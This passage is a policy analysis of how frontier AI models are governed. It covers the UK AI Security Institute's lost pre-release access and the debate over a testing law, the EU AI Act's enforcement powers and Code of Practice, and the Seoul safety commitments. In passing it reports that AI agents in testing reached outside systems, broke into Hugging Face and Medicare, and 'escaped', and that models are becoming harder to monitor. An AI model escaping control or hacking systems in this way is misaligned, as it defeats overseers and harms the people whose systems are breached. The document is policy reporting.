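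| 24 September | The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies have reviewed them | Politico, citing unnamed sources |
| 11 October | The White House has reversed its position after British lobbying | The Telegraph |
| 12 October | AISI is evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to evaluate before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete wrote to the Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons on 9 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*,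 covered AI's risks and benefits to national security but not AISI's lack of access to the model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had made the request, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that Washington had taken this approach to "every new frontier model" because the developers were American companies. The official also said that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, Mint reports.

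This explanation would fit both the refusal of Mythos 5.1 and the testing of GPT-6 Astra if American agencies had finished with Astra but not with Mythos. Nobody has confirmed that on the record. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the White House's request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic explained only that the model was available to a set of American organisations.

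Another possible reason is that AISI's test of Mythos 5 in July had let agents reach people and systems outside the institute, which could reasonably have made a developer hesitate to send AISI a successor model. But no source gives this as the reason, and it would not explain why Anthropic also excluded every other foreign organisation.

The Indian Express notes that British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that evaluations of the latest models were under way "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That wording suggests there had been an issue to resolve.

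Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the government got access back after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the real gap could have been longer or shorter. AISI waited at least 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, one of the world's most capable models, and there has been no public statement that it ever received the model. It is also unclear whether AISI tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before their launch. Narayan's example does not prove that AISI again sees models before anyone else outside the company, because Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access.

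Testing after release is still useful, but unless the developer provides a special version, AISI has to test the public one, whose safeguards hide some of the model's abilities. People are also already using the model by the time AISI finds a flaw.

### What brought access back

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. If the newspaper is right, this is one of the few cases in which a dependent state changed an American decision about AI. Britain had a good argument, which was that Washington would lose a capable second tester by shutting AISI out. AISI has more money than its American counterpart and a longer public record, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both praised its work.

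But the reported request was for a delay, so British access would have resumed without any lobbying if American agencies finished their reviews in early October. The White House has not published its reasons, and both accounts fit the known dates.

It is clearer that the US government could take the access away. In June the Commerce Department had used a letter that threatened criminal penalties. In September, if Politico's sources were right, a request was enough to interrupt relationships that AISI had built over almost three years. Anthropic seems to have complied, and OpenAI did not comment publicly on whether it had. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

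According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Other governments would then depend on American findings that Washington may not publish. The Trump administration had already declined to release its framework for AI security.

### Britain's use of the findings

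AISI's findings have changed British ministers' actions more visibly than developers'. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos, and AISI found it substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before. About a week after the announcement, ministers cited the result in the government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which told companies to change how they defended themselves. Anthropic had also publicised the model's abilities, but a company has an interest in making its product sound powerful, whereas the government could say its own staff had checked.

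In a November letter, AISI told Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

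The government's latest Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

The institute will need to spend some of it on harder tests. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy, its most difficult hacking simulation, which represents the network of a company with valuable commercial research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated company had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards, so a real attack would be harder, but AISI thinks the models can do more than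 it was able to measure.

It is not clear whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But the result shows that AISI was still testing OpenAI's most advanced models in late 2026 and could publish findings that a developer might have preferred to keep private.

### The argument over a testing law

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, a delay that LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister answered that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules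 as UK lags* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties later called for binding rules.

Narayan gave the fullest defence of voluntary testing at the July hearing. He argued that the important question was whether Britain could examine models before their release, and at the time it could. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access by law, and Britain was the only one with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that the government had won this access through the quality of its testers, so anyone who wanted to replace the arrangement had to show that a law would work better. He called the access already "very tenuous", however, and did not rule out putting it into law later.

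He also thought blocking models was impractical, because capable Chinese models were spreading openly and Britain had no authority over their developers. Britain therefore had to prepare its companies and public services for models it could not stop.

The weakness in his argument became obvious within two months, when a developer withheld a model and Britain had no legal right to ask for it. Supporters of a law can argue that companies may cooperate with a tester for years, then stop when a model is most dangerous or when their government tells them to. The summer's incidents added to the pressure. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

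A Commons committee report, *Guardrails for Growth*, has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under the bill, developers of high-risk systems would have to prove their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access and report incidents. A regulator could pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

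The committee wants this regulator to be separate from AISI, whereas the LabourList article proposed AISI for the job. Separation seems wiser, because developers show AISI their unreleased models and how their safeguards work partly because it cannot punish them. They would probably share less with an institution that could fine them for what it found. However, a new regulator would need its own technical staff or would have to trust AISI's judgement.

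Independence from Parliament is less attractive. In September the Business and Trade Committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A law could set out the institute's duties to Parliament as well as developers' duties to the institute.

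eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a testing law would also have to define what developers must submit. A model that only answers questions poses a different risk from the same model with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs. A narrow definition would miss the systems behind the summer's incidents, while a broad one could require a new test every time a company connected its model to another tool.

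The government has moved some way towards legislation. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers are considering whether to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that escape human control. They are also considering how companies should report near misses. Burnham's proposals of 30 November include checks by independent experts, but he asked the companies to cooperate and did not announce a duty to submit models.

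### Could a British law reach a company abroad?

Britain can set conditions on products sold there, wherever the seller is based. A law could forbid developers to release a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it, and a regulator could fine those that broke it. Narayan told the July hearing that none of the leading developers were incorporated in Britain or did their training there. Britain has more leverage than this suggests, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A government can inspect an office and fine a local subsidiary, although it cannot easily seize a model that runs on servers in America.

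Britain has had mixed results with other technology laws. The Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with British users, and in July 2025 Reddit and several other American platforms began checking the ages of users in Britain to comply. The American message board 4chan, which has no British business to protect, refused to pay a £20,000 fine and sued the regulator in the United States. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. That August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

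Frontier developers have British customers and staff, which makes them more like Reddit than 4chan. They would probably comply with a testing law if the tests were quick and their own government did not object. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol went on general sale, so such a law would have given their developers a choice between showing the models to AISI and delaying their British launch.

It would have done much less about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so there was no British sale for Parliament to regulate. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models in this way. A law could instead demand access to any model whose developer does other business in Britain, but Anthropic might respond by doing less business there.

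The US government could also forbid testing that British law required. If a formal export control stopped Anthropic from showing a model to foreigners, the company would face prosecution in the United States for obeying British law, and it would almost certainly obey American law. Britain accounts for only about 3 percent of the world economy. The British regulator would then have to allow the untested model into Britain or deny British citizens access to it, as the June order did.

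A statute could help more against an informal request from the White House. A company could answer that British law gave it no choice, and American officials would have to decide whether to start an open legal conflict with an ally. They might still do so, but the law would make their pressure more visible and riskier for them than it was in September. This is the strongest argument for a statute, and it depends on American officials caring about that risk.

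Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a route that needs less cooperation from Washington. AISI could help set testing requirements for AI in power stations and other critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service could certify domestic firms to carry out the tests. Developers that wanted to sell to those customers would have to meet the requirements. This would turn the government's purchasing into influence, as the Pentagon's contract did for some of Anthropic's restrictions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that the plan would widen AISI's remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

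### Sharing the institute with other countries

A test that several governments require is harder for a developer to refuse than one that only Britain requires. On 30 June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on working together to ensure that developers build advanced AI safely and that its risks are understood and managed. Germany is a larger market than Britain and would gain from AISI's experience. But the statement does not give either country the power to order OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over a model, and there is no public sign that it has changed what any developer does.

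AISI signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May to share research findings and work on good testing practice. Burnham now offers AISI's expertise to other countries too. Partners can use the institute's methods and software immediately, but it is harder for AISI to share what it learns about a developer's unreleased model. The developer may not want another government to have that information, and sharing it would give the developer another reason to end AISI's access.

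Burnham hopes the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants people to stay in control of AI systems, developers to be open about risks and incidents, independent experts to check their work, and the technology to serve the public. The compact would need American and Chinese consent, according to the Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, and one British official spoke of building something like a coalition of the willing. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Burnham will take over the presidency from Trump.

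## The European Union's AI Act: binding law without leading laboratories

The European Union (EU) has the legal right to examine AI models, which Britain's skilled testers lack, but it is still building the facilities to use that right. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets binding duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers that break them since 2 August 2026. Nearly all the companies that face the strictest rules are American or Chinese, so the Act is a good test of whether a government can constrain developers based elsewhere.

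### Two tiers of duties

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market a provider. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
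- publish a summary of the material they used for training

Developers of open-source models do not have the first two duties unless the model falls into the stricter tier.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That threshold is about a third of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the first tier includes many companies that are not frontier developers.

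The stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", which could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

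The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now low. Isambard-AI could perform that much computation in about two months, at a rental cost of roughly $16 million, and the computing time that India promised Sarvam would be enough to reach the threshold twice. But the threshold can miss strong models such as DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the assumptions used for Isambard. The Commission can also put a model in the stricter tier because of its abilities, so a developer that trains efficiently cannot be sure of avoiding that tier by staying below the threshold.

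### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are short and general, so the Commission invited 13 independent experts to write a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) has a safety and security chapter, mainly for models with systemic risk, and chapters on transparency and copyright for every provider. Ten of its 12 commitments are in the safety chapter, which applied to an estimated 5 to 15 companies worldwide (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

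A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework listing the risks it will look for, the point at which each becomes unacceptable, and the safeguards it will add before then. When the company releases a model, it sends the AI Office a report on how it applied the framework. It normally has to let qualified outsiders test the model too, but it can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed or if it cannot find a suitable tester.

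Signatories also agree to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and some other harms within 15 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team had recorded it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it makes the Commission's supervision more predictable. The Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code and to ask them for less paperwork. It must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

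Most of the leading American developers signed. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It considered the copyright rules an overreach.

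Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Meta's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Some of the main publishers of open-weight models are therefore outside the Code.

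### What the Commission can do

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It now has five main powers.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies | At least two rounds of requests |
| Test a model, with access from the provider | If the information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | None |
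| Require new safeguards | If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Fine a provider | After sending it the preliminary findings and hearing its reply | None |

*Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent cap applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, somewhat less than the earlier estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one frontier training run. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on models, giving misleading answers or refusing to let it test a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

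The Commission's power to withdraw a model resembles what the US government did to Anthropic in June, but it would cover only the European market. It is much weaker against open-weight models, because an order to stop offering one in Europe would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The European Commission's most practical power under the AI Act may be its lesser-known ability to turn a company's promises into legal obligations. Under *Article 93*, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to add safeguards during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then close the matter by making that offer legally binding, which Anthropic's voluntary agreements with Britain never were.

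The European Commission says its first choice is to use informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it intends to use formal powers when these are not enough. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The first formal steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The rest went to more than 30 companies that had not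 published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which understates their force. A company may ignore a simple request about other AI systems, but under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, a provider of a general-purpose model must supply the information or risk a fine from the Commission.

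The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a report by German and Swiss news agencies. She argued that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions in the autumn. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises reporting that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the answers arrived on 24 November.

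On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A case would face a legal difficulty because the incidents happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger for models that were already on sale in Europe when they escaped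 than for a model that was never released.

### What developers have changed

The clearest sign of the EU's influence is that developers now report to Brussels. At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, which had no such reporting duty, did not learn of the Medicare breach for almost three months. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI found the Australian breach later, and companies have other reasons to warn a regulator that will soon be able to fine them. But a reporting duty gives companies a legal reason to notify the Commission early.

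The Act deserves less credit for the safety frameworks that developers have published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had one before the Code existed, and many companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. xAI is the best case for European influence. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for a final version, and published that version in August, three weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter. The timing suggests that the Code influenced xAI, although the company has not said so.

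The Code has also shaped a template that developers can use to write these documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on California's law on frontier models. A company that follows the template will cover most of what the EU asks for, whether or not it sells much in Europe, but METR cannot require anyone to use it.

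Compliance with the simpler duties has been patchy. More than 30 companies had no detailed summary of their training data when the AI Office wrote to them, a year after the duty began. They may have had a good excuse for models released before August 2025, since the deadline for those is August 2027.

There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or withholding a model because of the Act's model rules. Meta and Apple held back AI products from Europe in 2024, but Meta's dispute was mainly about privacy law and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September 2026 but did not attribute the restriction to the Act. Commission officials declined to discuss the availability of particular models in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

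Some changes may be invisible to the public, because developers send their detailed model reports to the AI Office in confidence and publish at most a summary. If an official objected to a weak test and the company redid it, nobody outside the company and the AI Office would know.

### Do European rules spread abroad?

European officials have long hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because keeping two standards costs more than keeping one. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views on whether the AI Act will have the same effect.

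Christoph, writing in 2026, thinks the AI Act mostly will not lead companies to apply its standards outside the EU, as the GDPR did. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. Most of the AI Act's duties, however, concern documents, so a company can sell the same model everywhere and give full paperwork only to European customers. Producing a second set of documents costs little once the company has paid for the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

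Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code already extends European standards beyond the EU. On this view, signatories will use the European standard everywhere because the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and a separate model for each market would be expensive.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to, because Christoph's exception covers the models Iradukunda has in mind. They still disagree about how much of the Code requires a different model. A developer will keep one version if a second would cost more than the developer loses elsewhere by following the European rule, and that comparison varies by measure.

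| Measure | Can a developer do it differently in each market? |
|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and customers | Yes, cheaply |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Yes, because they run separately from the model |
| Training the model to refuse | Only by keeping two versions |
| Testing the model's abilities | Hardly, because one set of tests covers every copy |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy |

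This favours Iradukunda on testing and security, which make up much of the safety chapter. If a developer tests a model thoroughly for Brussels, customers in Kenya or Canada benefit too. Christoph is probably right about the rest. Filters are among the main protections against misuse, and a developer could turn them down for users outside Europe. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in June, but that order depended on nationality, whereas companies can estimate a user's location much more easily and routinely offer different features in different countries.

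The effect is also limited to companies that want European customers. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might indicate which norms will shape global expectations for frontier AI. For that to happen, developers that have not signed the Code would also have to follow it, and there is little evidence so far that Meta or the Chinese companies do.

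### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

European rules can also spread when other governments copy them. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They chose places that host no developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below that threshold on published estimates, so France and Canada are in the sample.

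Five researchers searched official gazettes, law databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They recorded individual provisions from the original texts in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them
- prohibitions, and ways of detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

When a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence, which most trackers of AI policy do not do. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

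Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies. Even the binding texts rarely addressed general-purpose AI, and three-quarters did not define it. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities, so regulators usually have to wait for misuse before they can act.

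Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all the evaluation bodies in the sample, like Britain's AI Security Institute, lack the power to act on what they find. Whether South Korea is an exception depends on what counts as a duty to evaluate. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large AI systems to assess and reduce risks, which they could hardly do without some testing, but it doesn't require them to evaluate a model in a set way.

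The survey is a draft and relied partly on AI models to extract provisions from the texts. It leaves out military and national-security rules, voluntary company commitments and court decisions, and it predates Australia's plan to require independent evaluation. Brazil and Chile are working on AI laws, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample, so the 22 percent could rise. For now, few jurisdictions have followed the EU in regulating the companies that build models.

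### A large market, an angry ally and a small office

The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, several times Britain's share, and few developers would give up that market to avoid writing reports. But a fine alone may not deter them. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals about eight weeks of its European sales. A ban would cost it all of those sales for as long as it lasted. The Commission's main threat is therefore its power to restrict a model, but using that power would take the model away from European hospitals, companies and programmers, as Washington's order did in June.

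It would also anger the US government. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and European users depend on American models and chips. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He argues that EU rules spread in the past partly because few people outside the industry paid attention, which is no longer true of AI.

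The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the Commission's powers over model developers took effect on schedule. The Commission has also been willing to punish American companies under other laws. According to etailment, it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its own services. Google's business depended far more on European search than most AI developers' businesses depend on Europe.

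Staff may be a bigger constraint than politics. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned to hire more than 140 people, but only one of the office's five units was for AI safety, whereas Britain's institute concentrates on testing. The Commission is now building secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. It also has outside help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* covers draft rules on how the Commission would choose independent experts to evaluate models.

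Without its own tests, the Commission has to rely on what companies tell it. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made this point in an open letter in November. They want the EU to check companies' claims itself, for example about computing power and test results, and to be ready to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The new whistleblower tool may help, because an employee can report a test the company left out.

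The Commission is also seeking agreement with other governments on common rules, through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that officials see a better chance of a global agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI. But the June order and September's reported request to withhold models from Britain both came from the executive branch, which Trump still controls.

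## The Seoul commitments and later company pledges

EU officials hope for common rules on AI, and governments have already sought worldwide agreement at four AI summits since November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The promise is voluntary, so it can work only through the companies' reputations or if governments later make it law.

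### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, where countries signed a declaration. Four leading developers separately agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

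| Text | Who signed | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together and develop policies on them |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | To cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
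| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | To publish safety frameworks and withhold models whose risks they cannot control |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI more accessible, open and sustainable |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | To spread the benefits of AI through voluntary programmes |

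*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the results of the first three summits as voluntary, and the New Delhi declaration is voluntary too. A government or company that breaks any of these promises faces no penalty.

The ministers at Seoul came closest to an agreement that could have constrained developers. They wanted to decide together when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk, for example by helping someone to obtain chemical weapons or by evading human oversight. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit. The statement from that summit, in Paris, contained no such thresholds. Britain refused to sign it, saying it did not deal adequately with global governance and national security. The American vice president, JD Vance,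 warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which set out less for governments to do than the Seoul ministers had planned. At the same summit, several developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful but do not limit what a company may build.

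### What the companies promised at Seoul

The first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments included most of the leading American developers, China's Zhipu and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. By 7 February 2025, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined, bringing the total to 20 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

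Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, shows that the companies undertook to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
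- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- follow a set process if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all
- tell the public how they were keeping these promises, and give their reasons if their approach changed

The promise not to develop or deploy is the most important one, and it depends on a comparison that the company makes itself:

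estimated risk − reduction from safeguards < threshold

The company estimates the risk, judges how well its safeguards work and chooses the threshold. It should take advice from its home government on the threshold, but only "as appropriate". A company could therefore openly break this promise only by announcing that a model's risks were intolerable and releasing it anyway. The signatories did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. If they had all written thresholds of that kind, it would be easier to check a company's comparison of the risk with its threshold.

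The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company a year behind the leaders could argue that the promises about risk do not apply to its models. That argument would be harder to use against the promise to publish a framework, which the company made as an organisation.

### Who published a framework

The companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. By the end of that year, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral has since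 signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have written an unpublished framework for the AI Office.

The Midas Project, an American campaign group, applied a stricter test by checking whether each of the first sixteen signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It found that ten had not. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* names Meta and xAI among the ten, although both had published something. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

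The publication dates are good evidence that the Seoul commitments changed some companies' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, and Google published one four days before the summit, so the Seoul deadline did not prompt those three. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in early February 2025, days before the deadline, and xAI published a draft. It is hard to think of another reason for so many companies to publish at once.

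Signing seems to have made a difference only outside China. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but published nothing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, published nothing either.

### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed check of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions each count for a quarter of the total.

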